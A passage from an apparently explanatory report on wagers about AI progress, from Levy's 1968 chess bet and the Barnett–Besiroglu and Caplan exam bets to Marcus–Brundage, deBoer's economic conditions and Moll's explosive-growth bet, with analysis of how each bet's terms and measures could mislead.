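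The 85% on Barnett's Metaculus question in October 2025 is much more favourable to Kurzweil. But it fits poorly with the forecasts on another Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* In February 2025, the median forecast on that question was December 2028. By October it had moved to May 2029, which implies only a little more than a 50% chance before 2030.

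The two questions have different criteria, and only about a third as many people had answered the one about the date. But the committee would be trying to arrange roughly the kind of test that question describes, a long one with informed judges. The lower figure is also close to Manifold's, so 85% is probably too high, and Kurzweil looks like a modest favourite at best.

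## Which wagers on machine intelligence have been settled, and who won?

Several bets on what computers can do have already been won or lost, though Kapor and Kurzweil's runs until 2029. The chess player David Levy won a ten-year bet in 1978 because no program had beaten him in a match. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who study the pace of AI, bet in 2022 that progress would be slow, and both conceded the following year. The economist Bryan Caplan expects to lose a bet on whether an AI can get A's in his exams, but he does not appear to have conceded. Another bet, between the writer Calum Chace and the economist Robin Hanson, came due in July 2026, but no result has come to light.

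### Levy and the chess programs

In August 1968 Levy, who was 23 and the Scottish chess champion, met the computer scientist John McCarthy at a gathering of AI researchers in Edinburgh. McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", told him that a program would be able to beat him within ten years. Levy bet that none would. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, also bet against Levy, and two Americans, Seymour Papert and Edward Kozdrowicki, later did the same. By then Levy stood to win £1,250, or about £7,800 in 2024 prices.

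Unlike Ana and Ben, the bettors hardly needed to write resolution criteria, because the rules of chess determine who wins. They only had to agree on what counted as a proper match.

The last challenger was Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University, which played Levy in Toronto just as the ten years ran out. Programs of that period calculated short sequences of moves well but planned poorly over the long term, so Levy mostly played quietly and avoided positions that rewarded calculation. In the fourth game he attacked instead, and lost. It was the first time a program had beaten an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, in a serious game. Chess 4.7 managed only one draw in the other games, so Levy won the match and collected his money.

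In 1984 Levy still beat Cray Blitz, then the world computer champion, in all four of their games. He finally lost a match in December 1989, when Deep Thought, which originated at Carnegie Mellon University, beat him 4–0. McCarthy and his friends had bet that a program would beat him within ten years, but it took 21.

The size of their error depends partly on whom they bet against. An ordinary club player would have lost to a program well before 1978. If they had bet against the world champion, they would have been off by 19 years instead of 11, because IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997.

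McCarthy was wrong about the date, and the machines that eventually won weren't the kind he had hoped for. They won mainly by examining enormous numbers of chess positions, which is not how people play, so he did not think their victory proved much about intelligence. In a 1997 review in *Science*, he compared computer chess to what genetics might have become if geneticists had devoted themselves to breeding fruit flies for racing.

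### Barnett and Besiroglu's bet against fast progress

In April 2022 a contributor to LessWrong argued that AI had a better than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called this strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would be reached by the deadline. Takers could choose a deadline of 1 January 2026 at even odds, or 1 January 2030 at three to one in Barnett and Besiroglu's favour.

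Two readers accepted. Tomás B. took the earlier date, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the later one and risked $1,500 to win $500, which made sense only if he thought it at least 75% likely that AI would reach two or more of the milestones.

The milestones cover exams, mathematics, programming, money and machinery. Barnett reviewed each one again before he conceded, and the middle column gives his reassessments.

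| Milestone | Barnett's second thoughts | State on 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing alone gives 25%, and 80% would not show great competence | Unclear |
| A training run using over 10³⁰ operations, or hardware costing $1 billion at cloud prices | Computing power for training was doubling every six months, fast enough to lose the bet | Unclear |
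| More than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine | Reached in 2024 |
| More than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first try | Incorrect programs could pass the tests | Unclear |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | A medal might be easier to win than he had been told | Reached in July 2025 |
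| A robot that washes and puts away dishes at close to human speed, breaking none | He still thought he was right | No demonstration known |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime | No qualifying figures known |

The two mathematical milestones were enough to decide the bets. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its o1 model had solved almost 95% of a 500-problem sample from MATH, though a stubborn opponent might have insisted on the full set. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system solved five of the six Olympiad problems, and the contest's graders scored its work at gold-medal level. So Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost both bets about five months before the first was due.

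The three entries marked unclear are hard to check, even though their claims look precise. A model can average well over 80% on MMLU and still fall short in one of its 57 subjects. Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, and they have largely replaced APPS with newer programming tests.

#### The concessions

Barnett and Besiroglu had both conceded and paid long before that Olympiad. Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December.

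Barnett conceded when it wasn't yet clear that AI had reached any of the seven milestones. He thought he would very probably lose, and that if he won, it would be on a technicality. He also preferred to get the matter over with. When a commenter told him that GPT-4 had probably reached the MMLU milestone, since it averaged 86.4%, he replied that he doubted it had passed 80% in every subject. He was also sceptical that OpenAI would very soon spend over $1 billion on training a single model.

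One of the winners accepted the money on the condition that they could reverse the payment if the world turned out unexpectedly well. This condition was sensible because the loser had conceded early, based on a forecast, just after being misled by earlier forecasts.

When Barnett made the bets, he thought he had a less than even chance of winning the 2030 one, but he took it because the odds were favourable. A few months later Google announced a large improvement on MATH, and he lowered his estimated chances of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. With those chances he would expect to break even on each bet. On the 2030 bet, for example, he stood to win $1,500 or lose $500. In November 2022 he said that he would probably lose.

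#### What Barnett got wrong

The error on MATH is the most instructive, because it concerned what AI could do at the time rather than what it would do later. When Barnett wrote the bet, the best published score was 6.9%, and he believed the test's creators, who had described its problems as difficult. He read the problems only after Google's result, and found many so simple that ordinary calculating software could do them. He also noticed that the 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a small model that was already three years old. Nobody had trained a larger one for the test.

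Barnett concluded that MATH was surprisingly easy, and that language models were not surprisingly good at mathematics. One of his opponents thought he was excusing his mistake too easily. The opponent argued that if existing models could do far better than 6.9% with a little more effort, they had been more capable than Barnett had believed, and he should expect human-level AI sooner. The opponent offered to bet again on a harder test. Barnett declined, saying he knew of no other good datasets and had been too careless the first time.

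Barnett's opponent made the stronger argument. Someone who underestimates today's models tends to set milestones that are too easy, whatever they believe about the speed of progress. But Barnett was right that a low score on a test can mean that nobody has tried hard to raise it, and that you learn more from reading the questions than from the score.

He may have been too hard on himself about MMLU. Another commenter pointed out that ordinary people score only about 35% on it and experts about 90%, so 80% is impressive even with four answers to choose from. The milestone was a poor choice because scores were rising quickly, and GPT-3 had scored about 45%.

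The structure of the bet also worked against them, because it could be a bad bet even if each milestone was unlikely. They needed at least six of the seven milestones to stay out of reach. If each had a 25% chance of happening and the seven were independent, at least two would happen about 56% of the time. The milestones weren't independent, since a better model tends to improve at mathematics and programming together. If the seven either all happened or all failed to happen, the chance of losing would be 25%. With partly related milestones, each still at 25%, the chance of losing lies somewhere between those two figures.

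Barnett later wrote that he was "quite shocked" that he had not noticed the poor reasoning behind almost all of the predictions. He made an exception for the prediction about the dishwashing robot, and nothing has yet shown him wrong about it.

#### What the loss says about AGI

Some readers had complained from the start that the milestones were the wrong ones, because an AI might become dangerous through its skill with software and still be unable to load a dishwasher. The LessWrong user who wrote the original post, and had by then withdrawn it, thought MMLU and APPS were the most likely of the seven milestones to be met. They are two of the three whose outcomes remain unclear.

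After the concession, a commenter argued that Barnett should now accept the view he had bet against and expect extremely dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett refused, saying that his forecast depended on what AGI meant. In two years, his median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025 for AI that does very well in university exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 for AI that radically transforms human life. He thought regulation, war and other delays could separate these two milestones by decades.

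That is a large revision, but he was justified in not revising further. If AI had failed to reach two of the milestones, that would have been strong evidence that AGI was not close, because an AI near human level should be able to reach at least two. But reaching two would not prove that AGI was close, since AI could do that and still be far from doing most people's jobs. Barnett made this point in 2022, when he told critics that AI would pass all of these tests well before it reached AGI.

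### Caplan's exams

In January 2023, while his first bet was going badly, Barnett made another, this time in favor of AI progress. His opponent was Caplan, a George Mason University professor who often bets against exciting predictions.

Caplan's colleague Alex Tabarrok had assured him that AI could already beat most of their economics students, so Caplan tested ChatGPT on his most recent labour economics midterm. The exam had six statements to mark true or false with an explanation, worth ten points each, and two short-answer questions worth twenty each. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D. In *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, Caplan said that it did a fine job of imitating a very weak student.

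Barnett writes in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that he was surprised anyone was unimpressed by this. Ten years earlier, a computer could hardly have produced a coherent answer to any of the questions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared Caplan to someone who meets a chess-playing horse and complains that it wins only three games in ten. Unlike Caplan, who was judging the score, Barnett and Aaronson were judging how quickly it had risen from nothing.

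Caplan ignored the trend because he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised, and he saw no evidence that AI was an exception. A reader objected that this rule would make Caplan right 95% of the time but would also make him miss every technology that matters.

#### The terms

Caplan published the full terms in *AI Bet!*, and they are unusually thorough for a small private bet. By 30 January 2029, Caplan has to give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choosing. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan marks the answers as if a student had written them. If it gets an A or A-minus on at least five of the six, Caplan owes Barnett $500. Otherwise, Barnett owes Caplan $500.

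Barnett paid his $500 in advance, and the two set the terms to account for the inflation they expected. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or unfairly marked, he can appeal to Tabarrok, whose boast prompted the bet, or to another economist they both accept. That person can throw out an exam and substitute an earlier one. If more than four exams are thrown out, the bet is cancelled and Barnett gets his money back. If either man dies or can't carry out the terms, Caplan's heirs keep the $500.

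Recent exams are a better test than old ones because a model's training data may include the old exams and Caplan's answers to them. Allowing only one attempt at each exam avoids Ana and Ben's problem with repeated tries.

#### The results so far

Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4, and both men tried it on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan reports with "no small dismay" that it scored 73. The cutoff for an A was 60, and only three of his students had done better.

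Barnett marked a separate set of GPT-4's answers and gave it 66. The two sets of marks show how much luck can affect a single attempt. One question was whether problems in the credit market should make a selfish person keener to stay in education. GPT-4 said no in Caplan's copy and got 4 points, and said yes in Barnett's and got 10. On the short question about the minimum wage, however, Caplan gave 17 out of 20 and Barnett only 8.

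Both men marked GPT-4 down heavily for one answer. The question asks whether mechanics' wages will definitely rise if the government starts licensing car mechanics without making their work any better. Caplan's answer is yes, because licensing reduces supply. GPT-4 said that a rise wasn't guaranteed. One of Barnett's readers defended GPT-4's answer, since a licence that is very easy to get might not reduce the number of mechanics. A student could make the same complaint about the marking, and the terms say only that Caplan should treat the AI like a student.

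Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had learned his published answers. Friends assured him that it hadn't, and he tested the idea with a new exam that he had never discussed online. Caplan reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 74 out of 90, the best result in the class and above the 50 needed for an A. This suggests that memorized answers don't explain its first A.

He had expected AI to get a C in 2023, a B about three years later and an even mixture of A's and B's by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He did not concede, though, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck.

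His figure is reasonable given what GPT-4 had shown. An AI that gets an A on 90% of exams would get As on at least five out of six about 89% of the time, leaving Caplan an 11% chance of winning. An AI that gets an A on 80% of exams would fail the bet about a third of the time. Barnett was also cautious, and said after GPT-4's first A that he wasn't yet sure it could win.

#### Has Caplan lost?

Caplan told The Guardian in *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023) that he would probably lose. Until then he had won all 23 of his bets that had come due. He said he was "almost always betting against drama" and that people had exaggerated the abilities of AI to him before, but this time GPT-4 had improved much faster than he expected.

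He also changed his mind about the economy, but less. He now thought AI would have larger effects, and sooner, than he had supposed. But he had expected almost none, so he said the effects could be ten times as large and still not be huge. The telephone and electricity had taken decades to spread. Barnett had made a similar distinction between passing tests and changing the world after losing his own bet, so the two opponents were closer on this than their wager suggests.

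The interviewer wrongly told Caplan that an AI had now got A's on five of his six exams. GPT-4 had taken two exams, on different courses, and nobody appears to have run the full test since. Caplan does not seem to have announced a concession or paid Barnett. Metaculus opened the question *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* to forecasters in 2020, and a copy from October 2024 shows it still open, with a median forecast of January 2025 from 34 people.

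AI systems have become far more capable since GPT-4, so Barnett would very probably win if he and Caplan held the test now. Caplan has little reason to hurry, because he has had Barnett's $500 since 2023 and, as he pointed out himself, inflation keeps reducing the real value of any repayment. It is fair to say that he got the forecast wrong, but the bet is still open.

### Chace, Hanson and common sense

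The bet between Chace and Hanson arose from a prediction that Chace reported in his 2016 book *The Economic Singularity*. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research group had won an important image recognition contest in 2012, said in May 2015 that he expected machines to show common sense within a decade. Hanson, who was reviewing the book, thought there was no chance of this.

Chace and Hanson set the deadline at 23 July 2026, which gave Hinton's prediction more than a year of extra time. According to Chace, he would pay Hanson $100 if machines still lacked common sense by then, and Hanson would pay him $5,000 if they had it. At 50 to 1, Chace needed about a 2% chance of winning to break even, so Hanson had to be about 98% sure he would win for the bet to be worthwhile.

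The terms are at the opposite extreme from Caplan's. Chace doubted that anyone could define common sense precisely, but thought that "you know it when you see it". So he and Hanson appointed David Wood, who chairs a group called London Futurists, to decide the winner without a written definition. Chace added that by common sense he meant something far short of consciousness or AGI.

Chace does describe common sense in his book, and Wood could use that description. Chace writes that common sense means having a mental model of the world that lets you predict what will happen if somebody does something. He borrowed an example from Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, who imagines throwing a chair from a stage into the audience. A person knows that people would put up their hands to protect themselves, the chair would probably do some damage, and somebody would be upset. A machine without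 common sense would have very little idea of any of this.

By that standard Chace has a strong case. Any leading chatbot can say what would happen to the audience and discuss what the theatre should do about it. The example has been in print for ten years, so it might be in a model's training data, but a judge could easily invent new ones with different objects and rooms.

Hanson could reply that predicting events in words is not the same as having a model of the world, and that AI systems still make mistakes no sensible person would. The first objection is part of the familiar dispute about whether AI systems understand, which Wood can't settle by asking more questions. The second is easier to judge, but people with common sense also do foolish things, so Wood would have to decide how many foolish answers are too many, because the bettors didn't set a limit.

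No ruling by Wood has turned up, nor any concession or payment. A copy of Chace's page from August 2026, a few weeks after the deadline, gives only the original terms. The two may have settled privately, Wood may still be deciding, or they may all have forgotten the bet. Chace looks the likelier winner on the available evidence, but the bet can't be counted as settled.

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander made a narrower bet about understanding with a reader. They disagreed about DALL-E, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions and often put objects in the wrong places. The reader thought that DALL-E failed because it had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem might require human-level AI. Their test had a deadline of 1 June 2025, and Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that he won. The result doesn't show whether later programs had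 acquired something like a model of the world or whether drawing the pictures correctly never required one. The same uncertainty applies to Kapor's argument about bodies and conversation.

### Too soon or too late?

The people who bet against Levy overestimated how fast computers would improve, while Barnett, Besiroglu and Caplan underestimated it. The error is easiest to measure in the chess bet, because Deep Thought eventually beat Levy, as McCarthy had predicted a computer would, and the date is known.

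For the later bets, the deadline gives only a minimum for when the person betting against AI expected it to succeed. Barnett and Besiroglu bet that AI would not reach two of their milestones by 2026 or 2030, but they did not say when they thought it would. Hanson gave no date. Caplan published a rough schedule, so we can compare GPT-4's first A with the date by which he expected A's to be as common as B's.

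| Wager | Who was wrong | Direction of the error | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, 1968 | McCarthy, Michie, Papert and Kozdrowicki | Expected progress too soon | About 11 years |
| Barnett–Besiroglu, 2022 | Barnett and Besiroglu | Expected progress too late | At least 5 months on the 2026 bet and almost 4½ years on the 2030 bet |
| Caplan–Barnett, 2023 | Caplan, by his own account, though the bet is still open | Expected progress too late | Almost 6 years for the first A |
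| Chace–Hanson, 2016 | No published result | Hanson too late if Chace wins; Chace too soon if Hanson wins | Unknown |

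## How do newer wagers define human-level AI?

Bettors who want to avoid arguing over the word "intelligent" usually replace it with a list of tasks an AI system must be able to do, such as following the plot of a film, or with official statistics, such as unemployment or economic growth. They use these statistics because computers that could do most human work ought to transform the economy.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote the best-known lists. He challenged Elon Musk to a bet in 2022, and Musk does not appear to have answered. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, accepted a harder version in 2024. People have also made economic bets. In August 2026 five people bet a total of $300,000 on whether American output per person will rise by 15% within a year.

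### Marcus's challenges to Musk

In 2022 Musk wrote on Twitter that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus thought this far too optimistic and offered to bet him $100,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, list five tasks that Marcus drew up with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. To count as AGI, AI would have to do at least three of them:

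- watch films and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
- read novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without just gluing existing libraries together
- convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can check

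Vivek Wadhwa, Marcus's co-author, matched the $100,000, and other supporters raised the pool to $500,000. Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet alongside Kapor and Kurzweil's. Musk had not replied when the article appeared.

The list is much more precise than "AGI", but it doesn't specify how many films or novels the AI would be tested on, how many questions it would have to get right, or who would mark the answers. The two sides would presumably have settled these details if Musk had accepted.

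Marcus offered Musk another bet in 2024, after Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025. The money on offer rose to $10 million. Readers of Marcus's newsletter complained that the new bet had no objective test. One thought that "any individual human" set an extremely low bar, because it did not specify which human. Another expected that by the end of 2025 reasonable people would be arguing that AGI had arrived, and wondered how Marcus would get Musk to admit that it hadn't. Musk does not appear to have accepted this offer either.

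### How many of the five tasks can AI do?

Musk never took the 2022 bet, so nobody has had to rule on the five tasks. A lenient judge in October 2026 would probably pass AI on four of them, but a strict one might not pass it on any, because of words such as "reliably", "bug-free" and "arbitrary".

Reading novels is the easiest task to credit to AI. The leading models can take in a whole novel at once and discuss why its characters behave as they do. In a January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, the chance of AI managing this before 2030 is 99%. A sceptic could still object that the answers aren't reliable. Suppose a model answers 97 out of 100 questions about a new novel well, but invents a scene in each of the other three answers. A human reader might forget more but would rarely invent a scene. Wadhwa and Marcus complained about such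 "bizarre and unexpected errors".

The evidence on films is weaker. In 2024 Google showed its Gemini 1.5 Pro model answering questions about a 44-minute silent comedy by Buster Keaton. But people have been writing about that film for a century, so the plot may have been in the model's training data. A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, argued in early 2026 that AI's visual skills were often still worse than a toddler's. An AI with poor vision could still follow most modern films from the dialogue, so a lenient judge would probably pass it.

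AI has clearly not met the cooking criterion, since no robot has publicly shown that it can cook in an arbitrary kitchen. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens in homes that were not in their training data, but wiping a counter is much easier than making dinner with unfamiliar equipment.

Current systems can probably write programs of the required length. The newsletter *AI #176 Part 1* mentions a customer who spent about $165,000 on Anthropic's Claude to rewrite a program for a different language or system. The job would have taken about three years of top-level human work, so it almost certainly involved more than 10,000 lines. However, Claude had an existing program to copy, while Marcus's task starts from a description in ordinary language. Taken literally, "bug-free" is also a standard that human programmers rarely meet at that length.

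Progress on proofs has been fast. In September 2025, Math Inc. announced that its system Gauss had converted a proof of the strong prime number theorem into code that a computer could check. The theorem describes how prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Gauss took three weeks, working from an outline by human mathematicians. One success with expert help, even on a hard proof, doesn't show that AI can convert any proof a judge might choose.

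Musk would have won if AI met just three of Marcus's conditions. Forecasters on the same Metaculus page put the chance that AI will meet at least three before 2030 at 96%.

### The bet with Brundage

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage agreed on 30 December 2024 that Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Both have promised to donate their own stake even if they win, so the result mainly decides which charities benefit.

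The bettors dropped the 2022 cooking task so that the bet wouldn't depend on robot hardware, and kept the other four tasks with some changes. For example, the AI now has to follow a film it has never seen without reading reviews, know when to laugh, and summarise the plot without spoilers. They describe the tasks as suited to three levels of human ability.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
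| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The best in the world | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into checkable form |

The pass mark makes this a much harder test than the one Marcus offered Musk. An AI that did all six easier tasks would still need two of the last four. Converting proofs is the most likely of these, but it would also have to match a Pulitzer-winning author, an Oscar-winning screenwriter or a Nobel-winning scientist, with little or no human help. So Marcus could win even if AI did every task on his 2022 list except the cooking.

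Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins. But people built AlphaFold for that one problem, so it doesn't show that AI can make a Nobel-worthy discovery largely by itself.

One reader thought the terms favoured Marcus, because the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks demand much more than AGI. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question gave him an 83% chance of winning. That figure is compatible with the 96% forecast on his earlier conditions, because Brundage has two fewer years and a much harder list.

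A panel of judges, whom both men must accept, will decide the result and may take months to do so. They will consider whether each task was technically feasible with modest resources, which the bettors put at roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. An AI can therefore pass a task that nobody has tried, so Brundage won't lose just because a task wasn't profitable enough to attempt. However, the judges may have to guess how an untried system would have performed.

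The bettors have already amended the proof task, after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The AI now has to convert the proofs in 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right. The papers may rely only on theorems and definitions that are already in computer-checkable libraries, or on ones that can be linked to those libraries with a limited amount of extra reading. An AI that succeeded with 95% of such papers would get all 20 right only about 36% of the time, and one that succeeded with 99% would do so about 82% of the time.

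### Hanson's automation bets

Economic measures don't require anyone to organise a test, because governments already publish the figures. Robin Hanson used this approach in 2014, when Musk and others were warning that AI was about to change everything. He later bet Chace that machines would lack common sense.

In *AI Boom Bet Offers*, Hanson (2014) reasoned that if software were about to take over many jobs, people would buy far more computers to run it. Computer and electronics hardware made up 2.3% of the American economy in 1997 and only 1.56% in 2012. He offered odds of twenty to one that the share would not rise above 5% by 2025, and a Twitter user called harryh accepted for $50.

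Hanson also bet Chris Hallquist $1,200 to $100 that the share of American income going to workers would not fall below 40% by 2025. The share had fallen from 64% to 58% over the previous decade, so for Hanson to lose, it would have had to fall three times as far in about the same time. On 1 January 2025 he announced that he had won, but that Hallquist was "nowhere to be found". Hanson had also offered two bets on the number of students taking computing and engineering degrees, but he does not mention any takers.

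Hanson's win over Hallquist is weak evidence about automation. Hanson thought workers' share had been falling mainly for other reasons and might keep falling. If it had dropped to 39%, he would have lost even if computers had played no part. He admitted that figures on software demand and the world economy would have been better, but he found them hard to get.

One reader of Hanson's post proposed betting that world output would grow by more than 7% a year in the decade ending in 2030. Another objected that industrialisation in poor countries might cause such growth. The first reader also offered to bet that three of America's fifteen most common jobs would shrink by 90% within thirty years. Such a collapse would be harder to explain without automation, but the bet might not be settled until 2044.

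### Freddie's bet

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the American economy in the next three years, an offer zeshen calls "Freddie's bet" in *zeshen's Shortform*. DeBoer avoided the term AGI because he thinks such words "let people move the goalposts endlessly", as quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*.

He set 17 conditions for a "normal" economy. If even one is false on 14 February 2029, he loses.

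| Subject | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Employment | Unemployment is no higher than 18%; at least 68% of people aged 25–54 are in the labour force; no occupational category has lost half its jobs; professional and business services have lost no more than 35% of theirs; software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers together have lost no more than 45% |
| Wages | Median pay in computing and mathematical jobs is no more than 60% lower after inflation; the earnings advantage of graduates over people who only finished high school is at least 30% |
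| Inequality | The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone equal) to 1 (one person has everything), is below 0.60; the top 1% receive less than 35% of income; the top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth; median household income has not fallen by more than 40% relative to the mean |
| Output | GDP after inflation is no more than 30% lower or 35% higher; productivity has grown by no more than 8% in any year and 20% over the three years |
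| Prices and companies | The S&P 500 share index is no more than 60% lower or 225% higher; inflation averages between −2% and 18% a year; the median Fortune 500 profit margin is between 2% and 35%; the five largest companies make up no more than 65% of the S&P 500 |

Most of these limits are very loose. DeBoer would still win even if unemployment reached 17%, or if GDP rose by 35% in three years, which is about 10.5% a year. He would probably lose on productivity first, because output can't rise by more than about 20% without exceeding that limit unless people work more hours.

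A trader on Manifold's market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* argued that the bet was self-defeating because deBoer would win if growth fell just below the wager's limits, even though such growth would be unprecedented and would support Alexander's view.

DeBoer could also lose because of one small occupation. His offer doesn't specify whether a category means one of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 23 major groups or one of the hundreds of detailed occupations within them. Only a catastrophe would halve employment in a major group in three years, but AI might plausibly halve the number of interpreters and translators, a single detailed occupation. zeshen sides with deBoer on every condition except this one. A reader of deBoer's newsletter suggested counting only categories with at least a million jobs.

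Traders also thought this condition was the least likely to hold. In April 2026, on Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal*, they gave it a 71% chance, the productivity condition 78%, and five others between 85% and 87%. If these seven conditions were independent, the chance of all of them holding would be only about 26%. But in February traders had put the chance of all 17 holding at 61%, presumably because the conditions are related, like Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones.

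According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), Alexander proposed ten years instead of three, and he and deBoer had not agreed by 18 February. No later agreement is known. DeBoer saw the longer period as a retreat, but someone can consistently expect AI to transform the economy within ten years and not within three.

### A bet on explosive growth

The economist Benjamin Moll had more success with an offer he made on X on 14 August 2026. Within two days he and four others had agreed on terms, which *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if American GDP per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Otherwise Moll and Andrew Ho win. MacAskill's side risks $60,000 and Moll's side risks $240,000.

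The bettors replace deBoer's 17 conditions with a single measure of economic growth. They compare each quarter's output with the highest quarterly output recorded up to a year earlier, so that a recovery from a recession doesn't count as growth. In the second quarter of 2021, for example, American output was about 12% higher than a year before, mainly because the pandemic had closed much of the economy in 2020.

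The bettors also agreed to count only humans in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. The fast-growth side wins as soon as the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes a qualifying figure, and later revisions can't reverse the result. But if the figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will wait for the bureau's third estimate.

Despite the title, nobody has to prove that AI caused the growth. This is a reasonable shortcut because very little else could make a rich country grow so fast, though a major war might. The American economy grew by 18.9% in 1942, when the country was arming for the Second World War.

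### Where tests and statistics go wrong

AI can pass a benchmark without having the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. Davis helped develop one such test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The test's designers expected that a computer would need common sense to answer correctly. By 2019 language models were getting more than 90% of the questions right, but they still made errors elsewhere that no sensible person would make. Davis and Marcus later helped write a history of how AI beat the test.

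Marcus and Brundage's tasks are broader, which makes them harder for an AI to pass by a shortcut. An AI could still answer questions about a novel by repeating its reviews, so Marcus and Brundage ruled out reading them.

A demonstration can mislead even when the AI really produced the answers. In December 2023 Google released a video in which Gemini appeared to watch a person draw and make hand gestures, and to comment aloud in real time. Google had given the model still images and written prompts, and had shortened its answers for the video, so viewers couldn't judge how well Gemini would handle live video. In the proof task, the AI must convert 20 papers without a failure, so no one can win with one carefully chosen success, but Marcus and Brundage set no such number for the films, novels or programs.

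Companies can't edit GDP in this way, but GDP can lag well behind the technology. The newsletter Import AI describes a paper that puts the output of the American AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025, growing at roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. The growth rate must depend heavily on that adjustment. The sector was still less than 1% of the American economy, so even very fast growth was hard to see in the total. Bivens reports in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S* that American economic growth slowed slightly, from an average of 2.4% a year in the five years to the end of 2024 to 2.2% in 2025.

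Electricity, Caplan's example of slow change, shows how long the lag can be. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate that American factories did not finish switching to electric power until the 1940s, about sixty years after the first power stations opened. If AI takes even half as long to spread, Moll could win his bet in 2033 even if AI had matched people at most work years earlier.

An exchange on Astral Codex Ten shows how easily bettors can confuse the two dates. It began with a forecast of a 25% chance that by 2027 AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A reader replied that employment in those jobs should then be collapsing by the end of 2027, and offered to bet on it at three to one. Someone else objected that eighteen months was not long. The objection is fair because employers don't replace their staff as soon as a computer can do the work.

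Economic measures also move for reasons unrelated to AI. In April 2020 American unemployment rose to almost 15% because of the pandemic. In a comment on Kling's newsletter, deBoer said he had found it hard to set thresholds that would not make him lose because of some other catastrophe. This helps explain why he allowed unemployment of up to 18%.

A lower threshold would make the bet easier to lose in an ordinary recession. In the comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, two people discussed a bet on whether the American unemployment rate would average more than 8% in 2027. The rate averaged more than 9% in 2009, after the financial crisis. The person who expected higher unemployment attributed it only partly to AI, so winning would not show that their forecast about AI was right.

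Slow social changes can have the same effect. Cafe Hayek's *A Bet Not Taken But My Offer of It Remains Open* (2025) repeats an offer first made in 2017, to bet $10,000 that the share of American adults in the labour force would not fall below 58.1% in any of the next twenty years. Nobody has accepted. That share is now about 62% and tends to fall as the population ages, so anyone who took the bet could win because of ageing alone. In *Hey, AI Job Doomers* (2025), ITIF, an American technology think tank, offers to bet $100 that the country will have more white-collar jobs in September 2027 than in September 2025. Population growth makes that bet easier for ITIF to win, even if AI removes some jobs.

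Like Barnett after his concession, zeshen separates progress on tests from economic change. zeshen expects AI to keep beating benchmarks faster than even optimists predict, but still thinks nearly all of deBoer's economic conditions will hold.

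## Who decides a wager, and what goes wrong when it falls due?

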